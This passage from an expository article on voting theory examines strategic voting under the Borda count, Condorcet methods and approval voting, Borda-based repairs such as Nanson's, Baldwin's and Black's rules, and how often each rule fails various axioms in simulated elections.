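| All five BAC voters report BCA | 10, 14, 9 | B | B |
| They do, and all four ABC voters report ACB | 10, 10, 13 | C | C |

Two of B's supporters can make B win the Borda count by burying A. If two of A's supporters respond by burying B, A wins again by 13 points to 12. Each side has a reason to get more of its voters to bury the other's candidate, but if all nine voters bury, C wins. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) reports that Borda said his method was "intended for only honest men".

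### False cycles under Condorcet methods

Burying can also work under a Condorcet method, but it is harder. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner and some voters prefer B. They already rank B above A, so they can't improve B's result against A. Green-Armytage proves that compromising can't help them either, because moving B further up leaves A's contests unchanged. They have to create a false cycle by making A appear to lose to a third candidate.

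In the eleven-voter profile, A beats B by 6 votes to 5 and C by 9 to 2. If all five BAC voters report BCA, C appears to beat A by 7 to 4. Since B beats C by 9 to 2, this creates a cycle in which A's victory over B is the narrowest, and minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Kemeny's rule all elect B. If only four of them misreport, C beats A by 6 to 5, the same margin by which A beats B, so minimax declares a tie between A and B. Electing B outright therefore takes all five misreported ballots under minimax but only two under the Borda count. Under Copeland's rule and the top cycle, five misreported ballots produce only a three-way tie.

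No Condorcet method can be manipulated in the five-voter profile. Only the two BCA voters would prefer a winner other than A, and they already rank A last.

Trying to create a false cycle carries the same danger as burying a candidate under the Borda count. In the last row of the table, C beats A by 7 to 4 and B by 6 to 5, so every Condorcet method must elect C, even though nine voters like C least.

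### Moving the line under approval voting

Under approval voting, voters can gain by changing how many candidates they approve. In the five-voter profile, B wins if everyone approves their top two candidates. If the three ABC voters stop approving B, A wins with 3 approvals to 2 each for B and C.

None of these ballots contradicts a voter's ranking, so they are all sincere in Brams and Sanver's sense. A single voter who knows the other ballots never needs an insincere one. If x is the best candidate the voter can make win, the voter can approve only x and everyone they like better. This ballot gives x at least as many votes as any other ballot that elects x, and it gives no votes to candidates below x. The winner is therefore x or someone better, and by assumption nobody better can win.

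If voters only divide candidates into good and bad, approving exactly the good ones is always a best choice, so approval voting is strategyproof. With finer preferences, the best cutoff for approval depends on the other ballots. Critics can fairly say that this kind of sincerity is too weak to reassure, because the tactics voters are most likely to want already count as sincere. Green-Armytage uses a stricter standard in his simulations. He assumes that an honest voter approves every candidate whose value to that voter is above average, and he counts any other ballot as strategic.

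Sincere approval ballots can also produce a result that most voters dislike. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC, three BAC and four CAB, and the C supporters approve only C. If the other six approve both A and B, A and B tie with 6 approvals to C's 4. If the A and B supporters each try to gain an advantage by approving only their favourite, C wins with 4 approvals to 3 each for A and B, although six of the ten voters rank C last.

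### How often could a coalition succeed?

A single vote rarely matters in a large election. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) notes that the share of profiles one voter can manipulate approaches zero as the electorate grows. Researchers therefore often study manipulation by coalitions. A profile is coalitionally manipulable if some group of voters could change their ballots to elect a candidate they all prefer to the one who wins under honest voting.

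Impartial culture (IC) is of little use for comparing how easily voters can manipulate the rules. In Green-Armytage's simulations with 999 voters, the Borda count, approval voting, minimax and plurality were manipulable in practically every election, because no candidate is ever far ahead. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, uses an extension of IC in which each voter adopts a fixed reference ranking with probability θ, called the concentration, and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced this model, the Perturbed Culture, in 1967.

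Durand proves that each standard ranking rule has a critical concentration. As the electorate grows, the probability that a coalition can manipulate the election approaches 1 below this threshold and 0 above it. A rule with a lower threshold therefore resists manipulation over a wider range of concentrations.

| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% | 0% |
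| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Kemeny, Baldwin, Nanson | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Black (also Copeland with five or more) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% | 73% |
| Anti-plurality | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The threshold for the Borda count, (m − 2)/(m + 1), follows from burying. Let A and B be first and second in the reference ranking. Every voter with that ranking gives A one point more than B. Half of the remaining voters prefer B to A, and they bury A by ranking B first and A last. Among all the remaining voters, including those who prefer A, B then leads A by an average of (m − 2)/3 points per voter. B therefore overtakes A if (1 − θ)(m − 2)/3 is greater than θ, which means that θ is below the threshold. Durand also shows that the voters who bury A can arrange the other candidates so that none of them overtakes B.

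The Condorcet methods fall into three groups, according to what protects a Condorcet winner A from the supporters of any rival B:

- Under minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, A is safe if the voters who rank A above both B and C outnumber those who prefer B to A, for every choice of B and C. In the model, these shares are θ + (1 − θ)/3 and (1 − θ)/2, which are equal at θ = 1/7. In the eleven-voter profile the numbers are four and five, so A isn't safe.
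- Under Kemeny's, Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, A is safe if A's majority over B outweighs all the defeats that B's supporters could inflict on A by burying. More candidates mean more possible defeats, so the threshold rises with m, to (m − 2)/(4m − 5).
- Under Black's and Copeland's rules, A is safe if more than half of all voters rank A above both B and C, for every choice of B and C. No coalition can then create a cycle at all, so this condition protects A under every Condorcet method. In the model it holds when θ is above 1/4.

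Durand tested these predictions on two data sets. One contains 11,215 profiles from Netflix users' film ratings, and the other contains 10,044 profiles from 162 American political elections collected by FairVote, an organisation that campaigns for electoral reform. Each profile has three to eleven candidates and more than a thousand voters. Coalitions could manipulate far fewer of the political profiles than of the film profiles, but the order of the rules was much the same in both sets and close to the predicted order. Rates differed by less than half a percentage point within the minimax group and within the Kemeny group, apart from some uncertainty about one rule. On the Netflix data, the Borda count was about as manipulable as Black's rule with three candidates and became worse as the number of candidates grew. Instant runoff stayed below 12 percent throughout.

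The agreement is impressive for a model whose only input is the number of candidates. The model assumes that everyone outside the favoured group votes at random, so it leaves out organised opposition, but this seems to affect the absolute rates more than the order. The political data are also limited, because many voters ranked only some of the candidates. Durand completed their ballots at random, which affects the lower places that voters use to bury a rival.

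Durand's model doesn't cover approval voting, because approvals are not rankings. Green-Armytage does include it. He used 21,474 responses to American National Election Studies surveys, in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100, and turned them into more than 6,000 imaginary elections with three to six candidates. A coalition could manipulate these shares of them:

| Rule | 3 candidates | 6 candidates |
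|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 3% | 22% |
| Minimax | 28% | 57% |
| Plurality | 29% | 70% |
| Borda count | 55% | 92% |
| Approval voting | 58% | 88% |

Approval voting thus does about as badly as the Borda count, and roughly twice as badly as minimax with three candidates. Its figures depend on the assumption about which candidates honest voters approve. Durand's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Towards less manipulable voting systems*, also found approval voting and the Borda count particularly manipulable.

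All these rates show how often a coalition could succeed if everyone else voted honestly and its members knew the other ballots. Real coalitions will often lack this knowledge, but the strategy is rarely complicated. In at least 92 percent of the cases where a coalition could manipulate the Borda count in Green-Armytage's simulations, ranking the challenger first and the honest winner last was enough. Some coalitions need a subtler strategy, but *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) reports that simple algorithms often find an optimal one quickly.

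### Voters who know only part of the picture

Holliday and colleagues tested how much a single voter can gain by misreporting without knowing the other ballots. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically under eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network received one voter's values for the candidates and one kind of limited information, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first or a table of who beats whom, and produced a ranking to submit. They measured the average gain over honest voting as a share of the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates.

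The Borda count was highly manipulable even when the networks were given only the winner of each head-to-head matchup. Black's rule also resisted manipulation poorly, presumably because it uses Borda scores when there is no Condorcet winner. Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. When voters and candidates had random positions in a two-dimensional space, even the best networks couldn't gain on average under minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule. In six-candidate elections, first-place counts were of little use to the networks except under plurality.

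These results fit the way burying affects the scores under each method. Under the Borda count, a voter often needs to know only which two candidates are in contention, whereas under minimax the voter must also know whether a third candidate can be made to beat the winner. Gaining by misreporting also took larger networks under Stable Voting than under the Borda count. The experiments didn't include approval voting, and each election had only one strategic voter, so they don't show what happens when several voters bury at once.

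### Comparisons without a model of the electorate

Every rate depends on the collection of elections used to calculate it. One way to avoid this is to call a rule more manipulable than another if a voter can manipulate it in every profile where the other is manipulable, and in some others. By this standard, neither plurality nor the Borda count is more manipulable than the other. Suppose alphabetical order breaks ties. In the five-voter profile, a single ABC voter can make A win the Borda count by reporting ACB, while nobody can gain under plurality. Now take four ballots ABC, four BCA and one CBA. Under plurality, A wins the tie with B, so the CBA voter gains by voting for B. Under the Borda count, B wins with 13 points to 8 for A and 6 for C, and no single voter can change the winner.

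Teplova and Ianovski applied this standard to rules under which everyone must approve exactly k candidates and found that no two of them are comparable. They also studied versions of the Borda count that give points only to the top k places. These are comparable only when there are two voters, and even then the full Borda count isn't part of the ordering.

*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure: the number of extra copies of a voter's honest ballot needed, in the worst case, to get a result at least as good for that voter as the best misreport. The Borda count does best on this measure, needing m − 2 copies however many people vote. A misreport can improve a candidate's margin over one the voter likes less by at most m − 2 points more than an honest ballot does, and each extra honest ballot adds at least one point to that margin.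 In the eleven-voter profile, a single BAC voter who buries A produces a tie between A and B at 14 points, and adding one honest BAC ballot instead produces a tie at 16.

Under most other rules, this number grows with the electorate. With 101 voters and five candidates, it is 3 for the Borda count, 50 for plurality, about 76 for minimax and 100 for instant runoff and Black's rule. Berker and colleagues prove that no Condorcet method that treats all voters alike can get below about half the number of voters. They also prove that no rule that treats voters alike and lets every candidate win in some profile can guarantee a number below m − 2 for electorates of every size.

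This doesn't contradict the high coalition rates, because it measures the power of one misreport, while the rates measure how often a group can misreport successfully. Instant runoff does well on the rates and badly on this measure because a single misreport can change the order of elimination, but few elections are close enough for that. Under the Borda count, each voter who buries a rival shifts the margin by only a few points, but all of a candidate's supporters can bury the same rival. With five candidates, 1,000 voters who honestly rank A first and B second can erase a lead of almost 3,000 points for B by ranking B last.

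## Can the Borda count be modified to remove its failures, and at what cost?

Two of the main complaints against the Borda count are that it can pass over a Condorcet winner and that it rewards clones. Theorists have proposed repairs for both. Three older ones keep Borda scores but make the rule Condorcet-consistent:

- Black's rule, the proposal of the economist Duncan Black, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.
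- Nanson's rule, from 1882, removes every candidate whose Borda score is at or below the average, recalculates the scores among the rest, and repeats. If all the remaining candidates have the same score, they tie.
- Baldwin's rule, from 1926, removes only the lowest scorer in each round.

All three elect A in the five-voter profile (three ballots ABC, two BCA). Black's rule elects A because A beats both rivals head-to-head. The other two eliminate C first, because its 2 points are the lowest score and below the average of 5, while A has 6 and B has 7. A then beats B by 3 votes to 2.

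The modified rules can elect different candidates when the majorities form a cycle. On the ballots five ABC, four BCA and two CAB, Black's rule elects B, who has the highest Borda score, while Nanson's and Baldwin's rules remove C and elect A. Nanson's and Baldwin's rules differ from each other in a 17-voter example from Brandt and colleagues, with four ballots ACB, five BAC, three CAB and five CBA. The Borda scores are A 16, B 15 and C 20, and the average is 17. Nanson's rule removes both A and B, so C wins. Baldwin's rule removes only B, and A then beats C by 9 votes to 8.

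Some authors use the name "Nanson's rule" for a variant, strict Nanson, that removes candidates below the average but keeps those exactly on it. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (Narodytska, Walsh and Xia, 2011) defines it this way, and reports that the University of Melbourne used these elimination rules from 1926 to 1982 and the University of Adelaide has used them since 1968. Marquette, Michigan, also tried one, but repealed it in 1933 because the count was too complicated.

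### Why a Condorcet winner survives every round

A Condorcet winner has an above-average Borda score because all of that candidate's margins are positive. Removing other candidates leaves the remaining margins unchanged, so the Condorcet winner stays above average in every later round. Neither Nanson's nor Baldwin's rule removes an above-average candidate, so both elect the Condorcet winner.

*Recursive Borda Aggregation* proves that this is the exact limit. A rule that removes candidates by Borda score is Condorcet-consistent if and only if it never removes anyone with an above-average score, because any such candidate could be the Condorcet winner in another profile with the same scores, up to a common multiple. For example, the ballots three BAC, one ABC and one CAB produce the same scores as the five-voter profile (6, 7 and 2), but B is now the Condorcet winner. A rule that uses only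 the scores must therefore keep both A and B. Among the Condorcet-consistent rules of this kind, Baldwin's removes the fewest candidates in each round and Nanson's removes the most.

Only Borda points guarantee that a Condorcet winner survives when the lowest-scoring candidate is eliminated in each round. Under any other scoring rule, a Condorcet winner can finish last and be eliminated in the first round.

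### What the three repairs lose

Like other Condorcet methods, all three repairs violate reinforcement and, with four or more candidates, participation. With three candidates, only Nanson's rule satisfies participation. Brandt and colleagues give a small example of Baldwin's rule failing it. Two ballots each of ACB, BAC and CBA produce a three-way tie. If a CAB voter joins, the scores become A 7, B 6 and C 8, so B is eliminated and A beats C by 4 votes to 3. By voting, the new voter turns a tie for their favourite, C, into a loss. Strict Nanson fails here too, but Nanson's rule also eliminates A, whose score is exactly average, so C wins.

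Black's rule is monotonic. Moving the winner up raises the winner's score, and it can't turn anyone else into a Condorcet winner. Baldwin's rule isn't monotonic, as this example shows:

| Ballots | Borda scores of A, B, C | Out first | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ABC, 2 BCA, 2 CAB, 2 CBA | 12, 11, 10 | C | A beats B, 7–4 |
| The two CBA voters switch to CAB | 14, 9, 10 | B | C beats A, 6–5 |

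The two voters only moved A up, and A lost as a result. Their switch pushed B below C, which left A facing the one rival it can't beat.

Nanson's rule elects A both times. With three candidates it is always monotonic, because moving the winner up never lets another rival survive the first round. With four candidates it can violate monotonicity. Suppose there are four ballots ABCD, two DBCA, and one each of CABD, DCAB and CDBA. The scores are A 15, B 14, C 14 and D 11, with an average of 13.5. D goes out, then B and C, and A wins. If the CDBA voter moves A above B, B drops to 13 and goes out with D. C then beats A by 5 votes to 4.

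None of the three is independent of clones, though each fails in its own way:

- Under Black's rule, clones help whenever there is no Condorcet winner, as they do under the Borda count. B wins the cycle of five ABC, four BCA and two CAB ballots. If a clone of A enters directly below A on every ballot, A wins by 23 points to 17 for B.
- Under Nanson's rule, A wins that cycle. If three clones of C enter directly below C, A beats B by 3 votes but loses to C and each clone by 1. A's margins now add up to −1, so A goes out in the first round and B wins.
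- Under Baldwin's rule, a clone can even hurt the original. With six ballots ABC, three BCA and four CAB, C goes out first and A wins. If a clone enters directly below A, B has the lowest score and goes out instead. The clone follows, and C beats A by 7 votes to 6.

If there is a Condorcet winner, clones of the other candidates can't affect the result under any of the three.

Nanson's and Baldwin's rules also differ when every voter reverses their ballot. Narodytska and colleagues note that a sole winner under Nanson's rule never wins the reversed election, but a sole winner under Baldwin's rule can. In the same eleven-voter cycle, Baldwin's rule elects A both before and after the ballots are reversed.

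The repairs have mixed effects on strategic voting. A single misreported ballot can have a far larger effect under Black's rule than under the Borda count, because it can create a Condorcet winner where there was none. This happens in the worst case that Berker and colleagues construct.

Under Nanson's and Baldwin's rules, it is hard to work out how to misreport. Narodytska and colleagues proved that deciding whether a single voter can make a given candidate win is NP-hard under both, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every profile, whereas a fast algorithm exists for the Borda count. This gives voters only limited protection, because the difficulty comes from having many candidates. With three candidates, a voter who knows the other ballots can try all six rankings.

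### Which of Young's axioms has to give way?

Only the Borda count satisfies all four of Young's axioms, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must break at least one. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* shows which one by adapting the axioms to rules that eliminate candidates in rounds. Such a rule ranks all the candidates, with those eliminated in the same round tied.

| Young's axiom | Counterpart for elimination rules |
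|---|---|
| Neutrality | Unchanged |
| Cancellation: if every one-to-one contest is tied, everyone ties | Unchanged for Baldwin; part of a stronger condition for the two Nanson rules |
| Faithfulness: a lone voter's favourite wins | A lone voter's favourite survives the first round |
| Reinforcement: winners common to two electorates are exactly the winners when they merge | A similar requirement, but only for the candidates who leave in the current round |
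| No counterpart | After each round, the rule ranks the survivors as if nobody else had run |

The weakened form of reinforcement has three parts. If two electorates would both remove a candidate first, the merged electorate must do so too. If they would remove exactly the same candidates, the merged electorate must remove those same candidates. And adding an electorate in which all candidates tie must not change who is removed first.

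These axioms do not determine how many candidates a rule removes in each round. Baldwin's rule is the only one that also satisfies a stricter version of the first part: whenever two electorates would remove some of the same candidates, the merged electorate removes exactly the candidates that both would remove. The Nanson rules differ over a candidate who ties with every rival head to head. Nanson's rule is the only one satisfying the axioms that always removes such a candidate immediately. Strict Nanson keeps the candidate unless all candidates tie. It is the only one that does so while also ensuring that candidates who survive the first round in both electorates survive it in the merged one, again unless all candidates tie.

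Condorcet consistency requires these rules to give up reinforcement; it does not come from the weaker faithfulness axiom. With only one voter, that voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner and therefore wins under all three rules. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule*, also characterise Baldwin's rule using a full version of faithfulness, which requires the social ranking to match a lone voter's ballot.

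The eleven-voter profile from the section on merging electorates shows how Nanson's and Baldwin's rules violate reinforcement. The first five voters are the familiar three ABC and two BCA, and both rules elect A. The other six cast two ballots each of ACB, CBA and BAC, which give every candidate 6 points, so under reinforcement they shouldn't change the winner. When the two groups merge, these equal points leave the gaps between the Borda scores unchanged, and C still goes out first. But four of the six added voters prefer B to A, so B then beats A by 6 votes to 5.

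Every rule that satisfies the axioms is Condorcet-consistent, even though the axioms don't mention Condorcet winners. This makes the elimination rules more than a compromise between two camps. Someone who agrees with Saari that the six ballots should cancel completely will still reject these rules, and should object to the axiom in the last row of the table, which lets ballots that had no effect on the first round decide a later one.

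### Weighting rivals by their first places

Another modification addresses clones. The Borda count adds up a candidate's margins over all rivals with equal weight, so a party can nominate extra candidates to add weight to the comparisons in which its candidate does well. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, Nehring (2018) proposes the Pluri-Borda rule, short for plurality-weighted Borda, which weights each margin by the number of voters who rank that rival first. If two voters are drawn at random with replacement, the rule orders candidates by how likely the first voter is to rank them above the second voter's favourite. A candidate who is that favourite counts as half a success.

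In the five-voter profile, A has three first places, B has two and C has none. A's score is B's two first places times A's margin of 1 over B, or 2 × 1 = 2. B's score is A's three first places times B's margin of −1 against A, or 3 × (−1) = −3. B's 5–0 victory over C no longer counts because C has no first places. A wins with or without C in the race.

Under this rule, removing a candidate never affects the rest of the result if every voter prefers the same rival to that candidate. This defeats the simplest cloning strategy, in which a party nominates slightly inferior copies of its candidate. The rule is also independent of clones who tie each other head to head, because such clones only divide a fixed number of first places among themselves. It never elects a Condorcet loser.

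Modifying the Borda count to remove its failures has serious drawbacks, as shown by an election with five ballots ranking the candidates ABC, two BCA and two CBA. In head-to-head comparisons, A beats both B and C by 5 votes to 4, and B beats C by 7 to 2.

| | Over A (weight 5) | Over B (weight 2) | Over C (weight 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 4 |
| B | 5 × (−1) | – | 2 × 5 | 5 |
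| C | 5 × (−1) | 2 × (−5) | – | −15 |

B wins, although a majority ranks A first. B and C are clones, since every voter ranks them next to each other, and if C withdraws, A wins. The rule therefore isn't fully independent of clones. It also isn't monotonic, because if the two CBA voters move B to the top, C has no first-place votes left, B's victory over C has zero weight, and A wins by 4 to −5.

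Plurality-weighted Borda also violates reinforcement. By Young's 1975 theorem, scoring rules are the only anonymous, neutral and continuous rules that satisfy reinforcement, and plurality-weighted Borda is not a scoring rule. A scoring rule would have to give second place at most a third of a point to agree with the five-voter result, but at least three sevenths to agree with this one.

Choosing different weights wouldn't help much. Nehring proves that if the weights change continuously with the ballots, and every candidate ranked first by some voters has a positive weight, the rule can't be Condorcet-consistent or fully independent of clones. Suppose half the voters cast ABC and the rest divide between BCA and CBA. A ties with both rivals, but B beats C, so B wins as long as C has any weight. If a few more voters switch to ABC, A becomes the Condorcet winner, but B's lead shrinks only slightly,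 so B still wins. If the weights also ignore candidates that every voter ranks below the same rival, the rule fails monotonicity too.

Nehring accepts the loss of monotonicity. In his view, voters who move B above C also change how much the comparison with C should count, so the result can reasonably change. That may be a fair answer to the problem he sets himself, which is to measure what is best for a group whose preferences we already know. It is much harder to defend to voters who made B lose by moving B to the top.

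### Which rule can violate which axiom?

The table below uses Schulze's rule to represent Condorcet methods that are independent of clones. For the ranking rules, it matches the comparison in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018) on every axiom that both cover. "Yes" means the rule never violates the axiom, and "no" means the rule violates it on at least one profile, which may have any number of candidates.

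Approval voting has two columns. The first assumes that voters only divide the candidates into good and bad and approve the good ones. The second compares the result with the full rankings of sincere voters, who may approve different candidates when others enter, leave or change places. The second column's "yes" entries for reinforcement, monotonicity and participation assume that all other approvals stay the same.

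| Axiom | Borda | Black | Nanson | Baldwin | Schulze | Approval, two levels | Approval, full rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elects a Condorcet winner | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Elects a majority's first choice | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Never elects a Condorcet loser | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pareto principle | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
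| Reinforcement | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Participation | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| IIA | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Modified IIA | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Independence of losers | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Independence of clones | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Strategyproofness | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

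## How often does each axiom fail in randomly generated elections?

Researchers have measured very precisely how often the Borda count passes over a Condorcet winner. They usually report Condorcet efficiency, the probability that a rule elects the Condorcet winner when one exists. In *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections*, Bruns and Ichim (2021) calculated it for five candidates and a very large electorate under impartial anonymous culture (IAC), which makes every possible tally of how many voters submit each ranking equally likely. The efficiency was 85.4 percent for the Borda count, 61.4 percent for plurality and 50.9 percent for anti-plurality. Condorcet methods have an efficiency of 100 percent by definition.

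| Percent, IAC, very many voters | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner exists | 93.8 | 83.8 | 75.3 |
| Efficiency of the Borda count | 91.1 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| Efficiency of plurality | 88.1 | 74.3 | 61.4 |
| Efficiency of anti-plurality | 63.0 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| Borda count plus a runoff between the top two | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Plurality plus a runoff between the top two | 96.9 | 91.2 | 83.2 |

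The Borda count is only slightly better than plurality with three candidates, but far better with five. When a Condorcet winner exists, the Borda count fails to elect that candidate in 8.9 percent of elections with three candidates and 14.6 percent with five. As a share of all elections, these failures rise less, from 8.3 percent with three candidates to 10.8 with four and 11.0 with five, because Condorcet winners become rarer as more candidates run.

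When a Condorcet winner loses the Borda count, it nearly always finishes second, as the runoff rows show. With three candidates, a Condorcet winner can't come last in the Borda count, so it always reaches the runoff. With five, it reaches the runoff 99.1 percent of the time.

### Turning probabilities into volumes

These figures were calculated geometrically rather than simulated. Wilson and Pritchard (2012) explain the method for three candidates in *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis*. They describe a large electorate by the share of voters who cast each of the six possible ballots. The shares add up to 1, so five of them determine the sixth, and every electorate is a point in a five-dimensional body. Under IAC all points are equally likely, so the probability of an event is the fraction of the body's volume in which it happens.

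A is the Condorcet winner if two inequalities hold:

- The shares of ABC, ACB and CAB add up to more than one half, so A beats B.
- The shares of ABC, ACB and BAC add up to more than one half, so A beats C.

The whole body has volume 1/120, and the region satisfying these inequalities has volume 1/384, so A is the Condorcet winner with probability 120/384, or 5/16. If the two contests were independent, this probability would be 1/4, but a voter who ranks A first helps A in both. B and C have the same chance as A, so some Condorcet winner exists with probability 15/16. Two more inequalities require A's Borda score to be at least as high as B's and C's. The region satisfying all the inequalities has 41/45 of the volume of the region where A is the Condorcet winner, and this fraction is the Borda count's efficiency.

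With five candidates there are 120 possible ballots, so the body has 119 dimensions. Bruns and Ichim's program breaks the dual of each region into simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles, then adds and subtracts the volumes of corresponding simplices to get the region's volume. Computing how often a Condorcet winner exists took 70 seconds. Computing plurality's efficiency required more than 39 billion simplices and a computing cluster. Earlier estimates from random sampling were within 0.05 percentage points of the exact efficiencies, so exact calculation is mainly useful for being certain about the small differences.

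Bruns and Ichim also prove a result that connects these rates to the yes-or-no table. If strict linear inequalities between the numbers of ballots define an event, and at least one profile satisfies them, the event's probability under IAC stays positive as the electorate grows without limit. The five-voter profile (three ballots ABC, two BCA) satisfies such inequalities, so the Borda count passes over a Condorcet winner in a fixed share of large IAC elections.

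### Is there a better scoring rule than Borda's?

The Borda count is nearly as efficient as the best scoring rule for three candidates. If first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, the most efficient value for second place is about 0.372, a result Wilson and Pritchard credit to Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker. That rule elects the Condorcet winner 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.1 percent for the Borda count. It still elects B in the five-voter profile, where A wins only if second place is worth less than a third of a point.

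The more efficient rule gains 1.4 points over the Borda count, but it sometimes elects a Condorcet loser, which the Borda count never does. This happens in 0.13 percent of all three-candidate elections, compared with 2.8 percent under plurality and 3.0 percent under anti-plurality. Wilson and Pritchard suggest that replacing the Borda count with the more efficient rule may not be worth the trouble, which seems right because the two rules differ so little on both measures.

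The Borda count and plurality mostly fail in different elections. Both elect the Condorcet winner in 81.8 percent of the three-candidate elections that have one, and neither does in 2.6 percent. When the Borda count fails to elect the Condorcet winner, plurality elects that candidate about 71 percent of the time. In these elections, as in the five-voter example, the Condorcet winner has many first places but also many last places.

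Volumes also give exact rates for two other axioms, again with three candidates and very many voters. A coalition of voters could gain by misreporting their preferences in 29.2 percent of elections under plurality, 50.2 percent under the Borda count and 51.9 percent under anti-plurality. The first two figures are close to the 29 and 55 percent that Green-Armytage found in elections built from survey answers, even though the electorates are very different.

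The other axiom is participation, which the Borda count always satisfies but Baldwin's rule does not. Wilson and Pritchard calculate that in 1.4 percent of elections, adding some group of voters who rank the Baldwin winner first would make that winner lose. This is the worst kind of participation failure, and it is about one sixth as common as the Borda count's failure to elect a Condorcet winner.

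### Why approval voting's figure stands apart

Bruns and Ichim also calculate an efficiency of 78.6 percent for approval voting with four candidates. This figure comes from a different model than plurality's 74.3 percent and the Borda count's 87.1 percent, so it isn't directly comparable with them.

Bruns and Ichim derive approvals from rankings by letting voters rank candidates as equal and assuming that each voter approves only the candidates they rank first. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways without ties and 50 ways with ties, excluding the ranking that ties all four. Bruns and Ichim treat every possible tally of votes across these 74 rankings as equally likely.

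If voters approve only their top-ranked candidates, approval voting looks a lot like plurality. Of the 74 ballots, 52 have one candidate at the top, 18 have two and 4 have three, so on average 70 percent of voters approve only one candidate. A voter who ranks A slightly above B and far above the rest approves only A, although many real voters would approve both.

Ties also make a Condorcet winner more likely. The published figures imply that one exists in 88.4 percent of these elections, compared with 83.8 percent when voters rank every candidate without ties. A fair comparison would need the Borda count's efficiency on the same 74 ballots, or approval voting's efficiency under several assumptions about where voters stop approving.

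### Simulating Arrow's conditions

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails much more often than the Condorcet requirement, but the rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, simulated elections with three to six candidates and 3 to 10,000 voters. For each combination, they drew 10,000 profiles under IAC and 10,000 under impartial culture (IC), which makes every ranking equally likely for every voter. They used each rule to rank all the candidates, not just to choose a winner.

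Their test for IIA takes every pair of candidates in turn. It redraws the profile 500 times at random, each time keeping the same number of voters on either side of the pair. If even one of these redrawn profiles changes the social order of even one pair, the original profile counts as a violation. The Borda count's violation rates, in percent, are as follows:

| Voters | 3 candidates, IAC | 3 candidates, IC | 4 candidates, IAC |
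|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.1 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| 4 | 56.7 | 73.6 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 74.3 | 94.8 | 99.9 |
| 30 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 100 | 84.1 | 100 | 99.9 |
| 10,000 | 84.1 | 100 | 99.9 |

With five or six candidates, the rate is at least 99.96 percent in every case.

The definition explains these numbers almost completely. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer A to B. If everyone ranks C last, A wins the Borda count by 160 points to 140. If the other 40 vote BCA and the 60 split evenly between ABC and CAB, B beats A by 110 to 90. No voter's ranking of A relative to B has changed, so IIA fails. With three candidates, such a reversal is possible unless at least two thirds of the voters agree about the pair. With m candidates the threshold is (m − 1)/m, which also protects a majority's first choice under the Borda count.

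A profile therefore passes the test only if every pair of candidates has a majority that large. Under IC with many voters, every pair splits close to evenly, so practically every profile fails. With three voters and three candidates, a profile passes only if all three voters cast the same ballot, because a 2–1 majority can turn into a tie. The failure rate is lower with four voters because a 3–1 majority is safe: the three voters who prefer A to B give A a lead of at least 3 points, and the fourth can reduce it by only 2.

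One can also calculate the exact rate for three candidates and many voters under IAC from the volume of the region that passes. All three majorities exceed two thirds with probability 10/81, so the Borda count violates IIA in 71/81 of elections, or 87.7 percent. The simulation found only 84.1 percent because 500 random redraws fail to reverse some of the profiles that can be reversed.

Pandit and Cutrone conclude that ranked pairs violates IIA least among the rules that always produce a consistent ranking, with a rate of 75.9 percent for three candidates and 10,000 voters. But in the example with 100 voters, ranked pairs also puts A first if everyone ranks C last, and B above A on the second set of ballots. There, B beats C and C beats A, each by 70 to 30, so ranked pairs keeps those two victories and drops A's 60-to-40 victory over B. The threshold for such a reversal is again two thirds,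 so with three candidates and many voters, the exact rate for ranked pairs is 87.7 percent, the same as for the Borda count. The eight-point gap in the simulation shows that random changes reverse the ranked pairs result less easily, not that ranked pairs violates the axiom on fewer profiles.

Pandit and Cutrone conclude that pairwise majority is the least likely to violate Arrow's conditions. This method ranks x above y whenever a majority prefers x. It always satisfies IIA, but it doesn't produce a consistent ranking when the majorities form a cycle. With 100 voters under IAC, this happens in 7.2 percent of elections with three candidates, 28.5 percent with four, 56.1 percent with five and 78.2 percent with six. The Borda count violates at least one condition in 83.9 percent of elections with three candidates and almost all elections with more.

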